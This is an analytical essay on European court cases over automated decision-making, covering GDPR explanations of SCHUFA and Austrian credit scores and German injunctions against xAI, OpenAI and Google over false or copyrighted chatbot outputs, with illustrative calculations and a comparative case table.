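Most of these distinctions become easier to see with numbers. Suppose that an invented bureau estimates how likely people are to pay from the number of payments they missed in the last three years (*m*), the number of times they moved house in the last five (*a*), and the age of their oldest account in years (*y*). It uses logistic regression, the method behind the French benefits score, which Blasek also mentions in connection with SCHUFA:

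```
z = 2.0 - 1.2*m - 0.3*a + 0.1*y

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

Nadia has missed one payment, moved three times and held an account for five years. Her *z* is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4, which gives a score of 60 per cent. The phone company accepts only scores of 70 per cent or more, so it turns her down.

If the bureau sends Nadia those two lines, she has everything needed to recalculate her score. Someone who remembers exponentials could do it in a minute, but most people could not, and a real scorecard would have many more inputs, each divided into bands. Sending the formula alone would not satisfy the Court of Justice, though the bureau may add it to a proper explanation. A description of every step would not satisfy the Court either. It would run for pages, covering details such as how the computer retrieves her file, which payments it counts as missed and how it rounds the account's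 age.

A statement of relative weight would be more useful. The bureau could write that one missed payment counts as much as four moves, and that one move cancels out three years of account history. In Nadia's case, the missed payment lowered her score most, the three moves together lowered it three quarters as much, and her account history made up for a little under half of the drop from the missed payment. She would then know which data the bureau used and which of them lowered her score, which should satisfy the court. The general weights alone probably would not, because they do not show what happened in her case. Dun & Bradstreet's phrase about "equal weighting" also described relative weight, without explaining anything.

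For a counterfactual explanation, the bureau changes one fact at a time and calculates again.

| Nadia's data | *z* | Score | Phone company's answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| As they are | 0.4 | 60% | Refused |
| No missed payment | 1.6 | 83% | Accepted |
| One move instead of three | 1.0 | 73% | Accepted |
| Oldest account ten years old instead of five | 0.9 | 71% | Accepted |

Each line is short and easy to follow, and a national judge could accept any one of them under the February 2025 ruling. If Nadia never missed that payment, she knows what to dispute. With only three inputs, the bureau can produce the whole table in seconds, which is far from true of a language model.

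However, the bureau chooses which counterfactual to give, and it will prefer an innocuous one. If it tells Nadia only about the missed payment, she will not learn that moving house two fewer times would also have been enough, and a penalty for moving is much easier to attack as unfair. The problem is worse if sex or age is among the inputs, because the most revealing counterfactual would then be the score of a man with the same record. A judge should therefore also want at least the complete list of inputs. The bureau's duty to show which data it used supports this.

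The other problem is that the last column of the table depends on information held by the phone company. The bureau may know only the score, so it can tell Nadia that she would have reached 83 per cent, but not whether this would have got her the contract. But the bureau can explain the score without revealing the company's cut-off, the kind of number Uber withheld from the driver in Amsterdam. Gaming is also less of a worry with most credit data, since someone who raises their score by paying bills on time is doing what lenders want.

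### Trade secrets go to the judge

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a member state to fix the result in advance in this way, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

The bureau has to hand the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data, as the expert's list of comparable scores in CK's case would have done.

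If Nadia's bureau objected to revealing the weight of −0.3 for each move, it would have to show the number to the judge. The judge might decide that Nadia should learn that each move counted, but much less than a missed payment, without learning the figure. That would give her most of the explanation while protecting nearly all of the secret. The judge could also put Nadia's data into the formula and check whether the result is 60 per cent. The Vienna court had asked whether judges should verify explanations in this way. The Luxembourg court's answer mentions only the weighing of interests, but a judge who has the formula should still run this check or ask an expert to.

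This was a considerable change for Germany. In 2014, under the data protection law of the time, the BGH had treated SCHUFA's formula, the weights of its elements and the way it forms comparison groups as trade secrets, as Blasek recalls. In April 2025, SCHUFA still withheld its algorithms and weights from people who made GDPR requests. Only general statements were known, for instance that defaults, insolvencies and frequent changes of address lower a score. That month, two months after the Luxembourg ruling, a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered SCHUFA to explain its inputs and weights and held that trade secrecy did not prevent this.

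SCHUFA's case for secrecy has some merit. German law already required bureaux to use scientifically recognised statistical methods, and Blasek notes that independent experts examine these methods and that the supervisory authority can see them. A competitor could also profit from weights that SCHUFA derived from decades of payment records. But an applicant cannot learn from an expert's general approval of the model why their own score was low, and the relative weights for one person's data reveal far less than a rival would need to copy the formula.

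### Four claims against SCHUFA

The cases the BGH decided on 21 October 2026, I ZR 227/25 to 230/25, began with letters that SCHUFA sent to four people in 2023. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), each letter listed the data SCHUFA held and tabulated the scores it had passed on to customers in the previous twelve months. The table gave the date of each score, a rating level, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the volume of credit, the length of the credit history, and general data such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. How far each type affects the score is disputed.

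The claimants already had a good deal of information. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), they wanted SCHUFA to explain how it had turned their data into their credit scores and to refund what they had paid lawyers before suing.

The claimant in I ZR 227/25 had a particularly good reason to ask for an explanation. His "base score" was 20.22 per cent. But according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the probabilities that SCHUFA had reported to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter contained no reason for the variation. The tenfold difference might have come from a change in his data or from SCHUFA using different models for different kinds of contract, but he could not tell which from the table.

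The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim. On appeal in October 2025, the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weight of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm.

The BGH set aside the parts of this judgment that went against SCHUFA, did the same in the other three cases, and sent all four back to Dresden for a new hearing. It found the two phrases about the strongest criteria and the meaningfulness of the score too vague. A vague order can be hard to enforce, as CK found when the enforcing authority decided that the bureau had already complied with her final judgment for "meaningful information". An order to explain the weight of every data type would be much harder to evade.

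The BGH also described what SCHUFA would have to explain if a score had actually affected a contract, and the letters of 2023 fell short of that. SCHUFA had rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to minus signs. It would have to explain its criteria for these ratings and how it weighs the data types against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. As in the ruling on CK's case, it would not have to provide a complex formula or an account of every step. The court rejected SCHUFA's general objection that such explanations would reveal a trade secret, because even a real trade secret has no absolute protection.

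The judges rejected one request, holding that the GDPR's right of access does not cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. In the invented example, Nadia can learn that her moves lowered her score, but not whether people who move often default more, or whether 60 per cent of people with her score pay. This is a serious gap, because a clear explanation can describe a bad model. Pfitzer points to new legislation on this point. According to Hubrig, a new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

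### Who has to prove that the score decided?

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, which is a condition of Article 22. The BGH found the rest of the definition met, since calculating the score is a decision and SCHUFA makes it by computer. But it held that a person is significantly affected only if a third party relied decisively on the score when it decided whether to conclude, perform or end a contract. The Dresden court had not established this for any of the scores.

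The claimant has to prove how heavily the lender relied on the score, but the evidence is in the lender's files. Several German courts had applied this requirement strictly. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), a man sought at least €5,000 in compensation and an account of exactly how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. The higher regional court in Nuremberg put the burden of proof on him and saw no reason for SCHUFA to help, because SCHUFA doesn't know how lenders reach their decisions either.

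Three weeks before the BGH ruled, the law professor Ruth Janal criticised the civil courts for this attitude in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal 2026). The title turns the EU principle of effectiveness into a "principle of ineffectiveness". Janal argues that since the Court of Justice's rulings, most of these courts have defended their old case law with new arguments instead of rethinking their view of credit scoring, and so have failed in their task of making EU law effective. Janal contrasts this with France, where private bureaux may not collect such data on consumers.

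The criticism applies particularly to the courts' treatment of proof. A court that requires the applicant to produce evidence from inside the bank reopens the gap that the 2023 ruling had closed, this time at the evidence stage.

The BGH largely agreed with Janal on this point. It relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. It expressly disagreed with six appeal courts: the Kammergericht in Berlin and the higher regional courts in Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. A claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score.

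Suppose Jonas applies to a bank on Monday, and the bank rejects him on Wednesday. He asks SCHUFA for his data, and the table in its reply shows that SCHUFA sent the bank a score on Tuesday. The table and the rejection email are the documents he needs. He should not wait too long to ask, because the table in the 2023 letters went back only twelve months.

Hubrig slightly overstates the change in writing that the burden of proof has been reversed. Jonas must still prove that he received a rejection and that SCHUFA sent a score. The presumption also doesn't help people whose score reached the other party by a different route. If a flat-hunter shows a landlord their own SCHUFA letter, SCHUFA has arguably transmitted nothing.

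SCHUFA can also shake the presumption, which in German courts generally takes less than proving the opposite. A bank's note that Jonas earned €900 a month when the loan required €1,500 would probably be enough. SCHUFA would have to get that note from the bank, its customer. The bank has some reason to provide a file showing that the score did not matter, but little reason to volunteer one showing that it did, since that would raise the question of whether its own lending breaches Article 22. Judges may therefore see lenders' evidence mainly when it favours SCHUFA. They can partly correct for this by asking how the bank treated other applicants with similar scores and by hearing the employee who handled the case.

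SCHUFA pointed out that banks have a statutory duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The BGH replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. That is surely right, and it resembles the reasoning of the Amsterdam judges who refused to infer real human review from Uber's protocols. SCHUFA has a fairer complaint than Uber, though, because Uber held the evidence about its own staff, while SCHUFA must answer for what someone else did with its score. Still, SCHUFA sells the scores under contract and could require customers to record what part a score played in a refusal.

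New EU rules on consumer credit may bring out some of this evidence earlier. Under a revised directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that rejects a loan application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated. The applicant can then ask the lender for an explanation and a human review. Jonas would then have the bank's explanation of how it decided. The directive doesn't cover ordinary phone contracts like CK's.

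### No refusal, no explanation

Under the BGH's condition, people who have not yet lost anything can ask what data SCHUFA holds and which scores it has passed on, but not how it calculated them. It is also doubtful whether the right to an explanation covers the base score. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to anyone else. If the Dresden court finds that this is true, the man with 20.22 per cent has no right under the GDPR to know how SCHUFA calculated his score.

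Hubrig considers this a disastrous course. In her view, the judgments turn the right of access from a way for citizens to control what others know about them into a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone who wants to check for mistakes before applying for a mortgage can ask only after applying and being rejected.

The text of the GDPR gives SCHUFA's position some support. Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions under Article 22, which covers decisions that produce effects. The Court of Justice also tied its 2023 ruling to cases in which a third party draws strongly on the score. A score that nobody uses has little effect on anyone. Lenders also need scores. The higher regional court in Munich, OLG München (2025), considered scoring normally justified by the legitimate interests of bureaux, their customers and the credit sector, and saw no basis for a general ban.

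But the text also supports the opposite reading. The duty to explain applies "at least" to Article 22 decisions, so these are a minimum. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without any request, normally when they obtain the data or soon afterwards, including the "envisaged" consequences. The Court of Justice treats these duties and the right of access as a whole. It would be odd if a bureau had to describe its logic to everyone beforehand but could withhold it from a person who asked before being turned down. One way to reconcile the two is to let everyone learn how the model works in general, but let only people with an adverse result have that result explained. The BGH's condition makes sense for the individual explanation but much less sense for the general weights, which SCHUFA could publish once for all 68 million people.

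The condition also determines who can find errors. If a bureau misreads a common kind of record, thousands of people may have scores that are slightly too low. Only those who fall below some lender's cut-off, realise the score played a part and ask within a reasonable time will get an explanation, and each will get it separately. The right is therefore useful to Jonas but a weak check on the model.

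SCHUFA presented the outcome as a success, and in practical terms it was, since the claimants had still received nothing beyond their letters of 2023. The four cases concern an old model, which SCHUFA began to replace in spring 2026 with a score based on twelve criteria that it describes as more transparent. No judgment in these cases ordered the change. By June, the federation of consumer organisations was already reporting complaints about the new score's transparency. The BGH interpreted the GDPR rather than a particular formula, so people whom a lender turns down because of the new score can also rely on its reasons.

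### Austria after the ruling

Austrian courts were initially quick to apply the February 2025 ruling, and that May one of them gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation. Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since insisted on the same condition as the BGH. On 11 June 2026 it annulled a decision that had favoured a man who first asked a credit bureau for his data in April 2021 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

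A mail-order company looked up a man's credit score on 14 April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score can lead to an automatic refusal. The data protection authority ordered the credit bureau to explain the logic behind the score, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025. It reasoned that the score was a decisive factor in how companies deal with customers.

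The bureau's lawyers asked whether it was enough that their client might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about the man. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled, as it had in December 2025, that a mere possibility is not enough. The lower court had not found that the mail-order company had taken any particular decision about him, so no one could determine whether the score had guided such a decision or how that decision had affected him.

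The German presumption would not have been enough to uphold this judgment, because it covers only the link between a score and a refusal, and the Austrian court had not established that there was a refusal. The case shows how hard a refusal can be to prove. A shop that offers a customer only payment in advance may never mention that it considered and rejected other ways to pay, and by the time the judges asked, seven years had passed since the company looked up the score.

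Neither the BGH in its October judgments nor the Verwaltungsgerichtshof in this case asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires an actual adverse decision. Both considered the answer clear enough from the 2023 ruling. The Dresden court had read the same ruling differently, which suggests it is less clear than they thought. Another national court could still refer the question.

CK would easily have met the condition, because the operator had refused her a contract based on the bureau's assessment. It is not known whether she ever received the explanation.

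## Language models: court orders over what a chatbot says

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates text and can be set to carry out tasks. German courts have ordered xAI, OpenAI and Google to stop particular outputs, and held the companies responsible for them, not the users who typed the questions. The courts did so even though the provider of a language model usually has no entry to correct when a chatbot produces a false statement, whereas a credit bureau that has recorded the wrong address can change it and run its formula again.

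### Grok's post about Campact

Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts under its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it answered a German-speaking user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, a German campaign group that, according to the post, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

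The Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) granted Campact an injunction on 23 September, seven weeks after the post. In its short decision, LG Hamburg (2025), the court said it had ruled without a hearing because the post was still online. Since the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point, so the court treated the claim as false.

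The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on an account it runs. It made no difference that software had written them. If anything, readers would give them more weight, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

The order forbids xAI from asserting or spreading the statement as it appeared in that post, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes a broader duty to ensure that xAI's AI no longer falsely claims that taxpayers finance Campact. This broader reading is fair because German courts generally extend such bans to statements with the same core meaning.

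The court took the case because a German post, written for German users, concerned a German association. According to the case summary *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok. The summary lists the status of the case as unknown, and it is also not known whether xAI deleted the post or changed Grok.

Campact could learn of Grok's claim because Grok had made it in public. If a chatbot makes the same claim in a private conversation, the group will probably never hear of it.

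### OpenAI and nine song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics for five songs, and a verse or chorus along with made-up lines for the other four.

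OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, but argued that the models contain only statistical patterns and that the user's question determines the answer. To show how a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose answers together made up lines from two of the songs. The example weakened OpenAI's argument, because the riddle spelled out the lyrics almost word by word, while GEMA's questions had contained little more than the titles. The judges concluded that the lyrics GEMA obtained had come from the model.

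LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025) held OpenAI responsible for its models' outputs because the company had prepared the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. A user who provokes an output with elaborate instructions may become responsible instead, but GEMA's questions were too simple for that.

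The court ordered OpenAI to:

- stop reproducing the lyrics inside its language models
- stop reproducing them in its chatbot's answers or making them available there
- tell GEMA how often and to what extent it had done so, and what revenue it had earned
- compensate GEMA for the damage, in an amount still to be determined

Each breach of the two bans can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. GEMA also asked the court to forbid OpenAI from attributing the garbled versions to the songwriters, a claim closer to the Campact case, but the court dismissed it.

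OpenAI argued it needed six months to phase out the infringing models. The judges refused to allow this because GEMA had sent a warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI had said it could train a new model in six months. OpenAI had already withdrawn one of the two models, GPT-4, from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025. The withdrawal did not end the dispute because, under German law, the risk of repetition generally disappears only if the defendant formally promises to stop and accepts a penalty for breaking the promise.

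The judgment is not final, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each ban only if it puts up €200,000 in security. It is unclear whether GEMA has done so or whether OpenAI has changed its models in response. The Court of Justice may also affect the outcome through a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges mentioned that case, which raises the same questions of interpretation.

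### Google's AI Overviews

A May 2026 ruling concerned a false statement that no human author seems to have made. Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" alongside the name of a Munich publisher. When someone searched for the two together, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and one of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

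The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher used the online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. The publisher and a subsidiary then obtained an injunction, LG München I (2026), which forbids eight statements about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does, and that users could check the links. The court replied that the overview had its own wording and structure, and contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the rules that protect search engines and hosting services from liability for third-party content. Otherwise the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made these claims.

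The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the text, which did not express anyone's beliefs.

The judges left open whether a provider must check an overview before anyone complains. They did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. That leaves room for a sensible compromise in which Google must check an overview only once somebody has reported it, since it can hardly have staff read every one in advance.

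Google will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### Why a false sentence is hard to correct

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model has no row that someone could delete to remove a false claim that Campact receives federal funds, as an official could in a ministry's database.

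A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. In an invented example, the model has to complete the sentence "Campact gets most of its money from…" and has only three options.

| Next word | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| donations | 100% | 91% | 70% |
| government | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| foundations | 0% | 2% | 10% |

At temperature 1, one in five users who ask the same question reads the false version, while at temperature 0 they all read the true one. But a different question, such as why the government pays for Campact, could make the false word the most likely of the three, and the model would then produce it every time at temperature 0.

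The 20 per cent results from a calculation with a vast number of weights, which also produce the model's sentences about everything else, so an engineer cannot look it up and set it to zero. Further training can make the false word less likely, but it may not work for every phrasing and may change unrelated answers. In the GEMA case, the Munich judges noted that researchers had found no complete way to prevent either invented statements or memorised text. OpenAI had told them that, as research then stood, a model could not unlearn a particular text.

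Many providers therefore add an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks it if it contains forbidden content. A filter is quick to install, but it can miss a paraphrase. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the false statement can return if the provider offers the model through another product without the filter. Letting the model consult web pages helps with outdated facts, but Google's system confused two businesses even though it had web pages to draw on.

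Whether a filter is enough depends on the order. The rulings on Campact and the Munich publisher concern what reaches readers, so a reliable filter would satisfy them. The GEMA judgment also forbids OpenAI from keeping the lyrics in the model, and a filter cannot remove them. OpenAI would have to stop using the model in Germany, train another that did not memorise the lyrics, or buy a licence, which the court expressly mentioned.

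### How to test whether a provider has complied

Even a ban on a single claim, such as the Hamburg order, requires a lot of interpretation. Grok could respond to a question about Campact's finances in many ways, and only some would breach the order.

| Possible answer from Grok | Breach? |
|---|---|
| "Campact receives a high share of its income from federal funds." | Yes |
| "German taxpayers largely pay for Campact." | Very probably, because the core meaning is the same |
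| "Some users claim that Campact is state-funded, but the group denies it." | Probably not, though a court might still ask whether this spreads the claim |
| "Campact says that it receives no state money." | No |
| "I can't answer questions about Campact." | No, but users lose accurate information too |

A filter that matched only the original wording would miss the second answer. A filter that blocked any sentence containing both "Campact" and "state" would allow the first two answers and stop the third and fourth, which are probably lawful.

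To test compliance, Campact's lawyers could write 30 questions, some neutral, some leading, some asking for lists and some in English, and ask Grok each one ten times. They would record the date, the version of Grok and whether it had searched the web. If any of the 300 answers repeated the claim, they could ask the court for a fine.

If none of the lawyers' 300 attempts produced the false claim, Grok could still be making it. If Grok made the claim in 0.2 per cent of its answers to such questions, the chance of 300 attempts missing it would be 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55 per cent. The lawyers would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. At the same rate, if users asked such questions 100,000 times a year, Grok would repeat the claim to them about 200 times.

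Repeated testing can also make a forbidden output seem more common than it is. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI system generates music. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the same instructions 176 times for one song and 124 times for another, while four attempts were enough for a third. GEMA said it had then chosen the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. One output is enough to prove that a system can produce a forbidden text, but it does not show how often ordinary users receive it. A judge setting a fine should therefore ask for all the attempts.

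The same problem arose in Google's case before any order existed. Google showed that the disputed overview no longer appeared and that a newer one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway because, by Google's own account, the algorithms might display the old claims again. That reasoning suits a system whose answers vary, since a few harmless answers on the day of the hearing are weak evidence that the old claims won't return.

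A fine is also less automatic than the Dutch penalties that Uber owed. The claimant must apply for it, the money goes to the State, and the court can impose it only if the company was at fault. A provider that had installed a good filter and tested it thoroughly could argue that it was not at fault for one stray answer. If courts accepted this argument too easily, a ban would become little more than a duty to try to comply. Rejecting it every time would give providers good reason to block every question about anyone who had ever sued them.

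### The right to rectification

The Munich publisher could not use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. Individuals can invoke Article 16 and complain to a regulator, but in chatbot cases this has so far been slower than the German injunctions.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct the date. According to noyb, the company said it could block the date only by blocking all information about that person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become responsible for European users. The Irish authority received the complaint in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025.

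That month noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT searched the web for such questions and no longer repeated the story. noyb still wanted the regulator to order OpenAI to adjust the model, because the false information might remain inside it. It is unclear whether either complaint had led to a decision by December 2026.

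The two complaints raise the question of what a provider must correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, so people can demand that a provider correct a chatbot's answers but not the model itself. The EDPB was more cautious that December. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, which regulators must assess case by case.

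After GEMA's victory, complainants can argue that a model contains a date of birth in the same way that it contains song lyrics. The Munich judges held that the lyrics were in the model although nobody could point to where it stored them, much as an image file can scatter the information about a picture. But the analogy works only for memorised facts. The false conviction attributed to Holmen probably appeared in no training text, and the model seems to have assembled it from plausible pieces, so deleting a source would not have helped him. For invented statements, a right to have the output stopped is more realistic than a right to have the model corrected, even if it means relying on a filter.

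### Twenty million conversations

Neither Campact nor Holmen could find out how many other people had read the same falsehood. The provider may know, because it stores conversations. A court in New York has ordered broad disclosure of such conversations.

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see what the chatbot had told users. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample for the publishers' material and hand over only the matches, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing details that could identify users. She reasoned that even conversations without copied articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. District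 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

No European order described so far requires this much disclosure. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to tell GEMA how often it had reproduced the lyrics and what it had earned, but not to hand over the conversations, so GEMA would have to trust OpenAI's count. The publishers can do their own count, and if ChatGPT reproduced a certain article in one conversation in a million, they could expect to find about 20 examples.

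A court order to produce chatbot conversations may let lawyers read those of people who have no part in the dispute and may have asked about an illness or a divorce. A European judge would have to take this into account. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a Swedish dispute over a building company's staff register, that a court that orders a party to produce a document containing personal data must weigh the interests of the people the data is about.

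Such a sample would also be much less useful to Holmen than to a newspaper. If OpenAI removes names to protect its users, it may remove his too, and then nobody could find the statements about him. A court-appointed expert would serve him better by searching the full logs for his name and reporting only how often the accusation appeared and when it stopped. This form of closed inspection would also expose far fewer private conversations than handing over 20 million of them.

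## What the cases share and where they differ

The Hamburg court took seven weeks to forbid a false statement by Grok, a language model, while Civio needed seven years to win access to the code of BOSCO, a far simpler program. A system's technical complexity is therefore a poor predictor of how long a case will take. Campact only had to show what Grok had written, whereas Civio wanted code that the ministry was determined to withhold.

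In the table, times run from the first request, refusal, complaint or filing with a known date.

| System | Claimant | Legal basis | Time to order | What the court ordered | What the operator handed over | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Organisations and two writers | Privacy (Article 8) | 1 year 11 months | Legislation not binding | Nothing about the model | SyRI ended; similar projects continued for years |
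| Dutch childcare benefit | Individual parents | Administrative law | About 8 years from the first rulings to the change | Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | Nothing about the risk model | All-or-nothing rule ended |
| French benefits score | 15 organisations | GDPR, equality law | No known judgment after nearly 26 months | Nothing known | Current code and weights, an internal study | New model in January 2026 |
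| BOSCO | Civio | Transparency law | 7 years | Source code | Two technical documents; no code by the end of 2025 | Nothing known |
| Italian teacher transfers | Union, later teachers | Access to documents, administrative law | 6 months for the code | Source code; later, procedure unlawful | Source code | Engineers found faults |
| Uber and Ola | 13 drivers, with Worker Info Exchange | GDPR | 2 years 8 months (deactivations) | Explanations | One short explanation known | Uber later stopped automated suspensions |
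| Deliveroo ranking | Three unions | Equality law | Decided December 2020 | Damages and publication | No formula | Ranking withdrawn before the ruling |
| Glovo, information | Three unions | Duty to inform unions | 6 months | Full information, with a penalty | Factors without most weights | Nothing known |
| Glovo, score | Three unions | Equality law | Decided November 2023 | End to discrimination, a plan, damages | One weight | Plan unknown |
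| Austrian credit score | CK | GDPR | Over 5 years from her victory to the EU ruling | Explanation | A phrase about "equal weighting" | EU-wide right to an explanation |
| SCHUFA | Four individuals | GDPR | About 3 years, unfinished | New hearing | Ratings for types of data | New score, without an order |
| Grok | Campact | Reputation | 7 weeks | Stop one claim | Nothing | Unknown |
| ChatGPT | GEMA | Copyright | About a year, not final | Stop, account, pay | Unknown | One model withdrawn before the ruling |
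| Google AI Overview | Publisher and subsidiary | Reputation | About 3 months | Stop 15 statements | Nothing | Overview gone before the order |

### Who won, and what they won

Claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 12 of the 14 rows. In seven of those, the winner was an organisation acting in other people's interests, counting the Italian union that obtained the source code. Campact and the Munich publisher sued over their own reputations. The other winners were the childcare parents, the drivers and CK, and the drivers had an organisation's support.

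Organisations have practical advantages over individuals. The SyRI coalition could sue without showing that the system had scored anyone in particular, which the two writers could not do. Civio could carry on after losing twice, while a rider who needs work next week might not dare to sue at all. But in CK, an individual's dispute about a €10-a-month phone contract produced a right that everyone in the EU can now use. Only individuals asked for an explanation of a particular person's result, and none of the seven organisations obtained one.

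Courts seem to stop or condemn a system more readily than they obtain a full account of it, though this has more to do with how operators responded than with what judges ordered. Judges condemned a system or stopped its outputs in seven rows, and ordered disclosure or an explanation in five. Of those five operators, only the Italian ministry clearly obeyed. A judge can condemn a system because of a known criterion, a published sentence or missing safeguards, but a full account has to come from the operator. The Spanish and Amsterdam judgments, which ordered an account but left the system running, are exceptions to this pattern, as is CNAF's disclosure.

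Three of the five orders to give an account led to further litigation. Two drivers returned to court to claim penalties from Uber, CK sued the city that would not enforce the decision in her favour, and Glovo's Italian company challenged the order against it. The SyRI judgment needed no such follow-up because it did not require the State to hand anything over.

Secrecy hurt operators mainly when they had to prove something, as the Dutch State did in the SyRI case and Deliveroo did in Bologna. It usually helped them when the claimant had to prove something, as in Uber's case at first instance and SCHUFA's cases before several German appeal courts.

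### The disputes that never become famous

Most people who challenge a benefits decision do so without a coalition or press coverage. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) studied such disputes in France in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*. They searched the administrative courts' public database for judgments citing the article that requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and found 163 from June 2022 to August 2024.

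All but two of the cases concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay money. The claimants suspected that a risk score had led to the checks on their files. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, acted in 90 per cent of the cases. He had trained in internet law before specialising in benefits, and the researchers think this largely explains why the argument appears almost only in that field.

The argument succeeded once, in December 2022, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing aid because the decision did not mention the algorithm. Other judges mostly reasoned that a score had at most selected the file, and that a sworn inspector had then made the decision. In 37 judgments they added that a decision could be lawful without notice of the algorithm. In five they faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm was involved, although the notice, which was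 missing, should have disclosed this.

Many of these claimants still won. The researchers' list includes 66 judgments in which the court annulled all or part of the decision on another ground. Those claimants escaped some or all of the debt, but the courts did not examine the score that may have led to their selection.

The team also tested the rights directly by sending requests in 2023 about 14 algorithms, from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six requests received a substantive answer, and five of those answers were refusals. Only Pôle emploi, the public employment agency, complied, sending the source code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails. Such refusals rarely reach a judge. The researchers found only two relevant judgments about access to source code in the whole period.

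The 163 judgments are a biased sample because the database is incomplete and one lawyer's way of pleading dominates it. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the targeting instead of the demand for repayment. The 15 organisations before the Conseil d'État are doing something close to this.

Still, claimants won something in 12 of the 14 prominent cases in the table, while the argument about the algorithm succeeded in one of 163 ordinary cases. Neither group is a sample of the systems in use, and drawing one would require a complete list of those systems. In France, Soizic Pénicaud co-founded an observatory to compile information about the algorithms that public bodies use, according to an Assemblée nationale hearing record.

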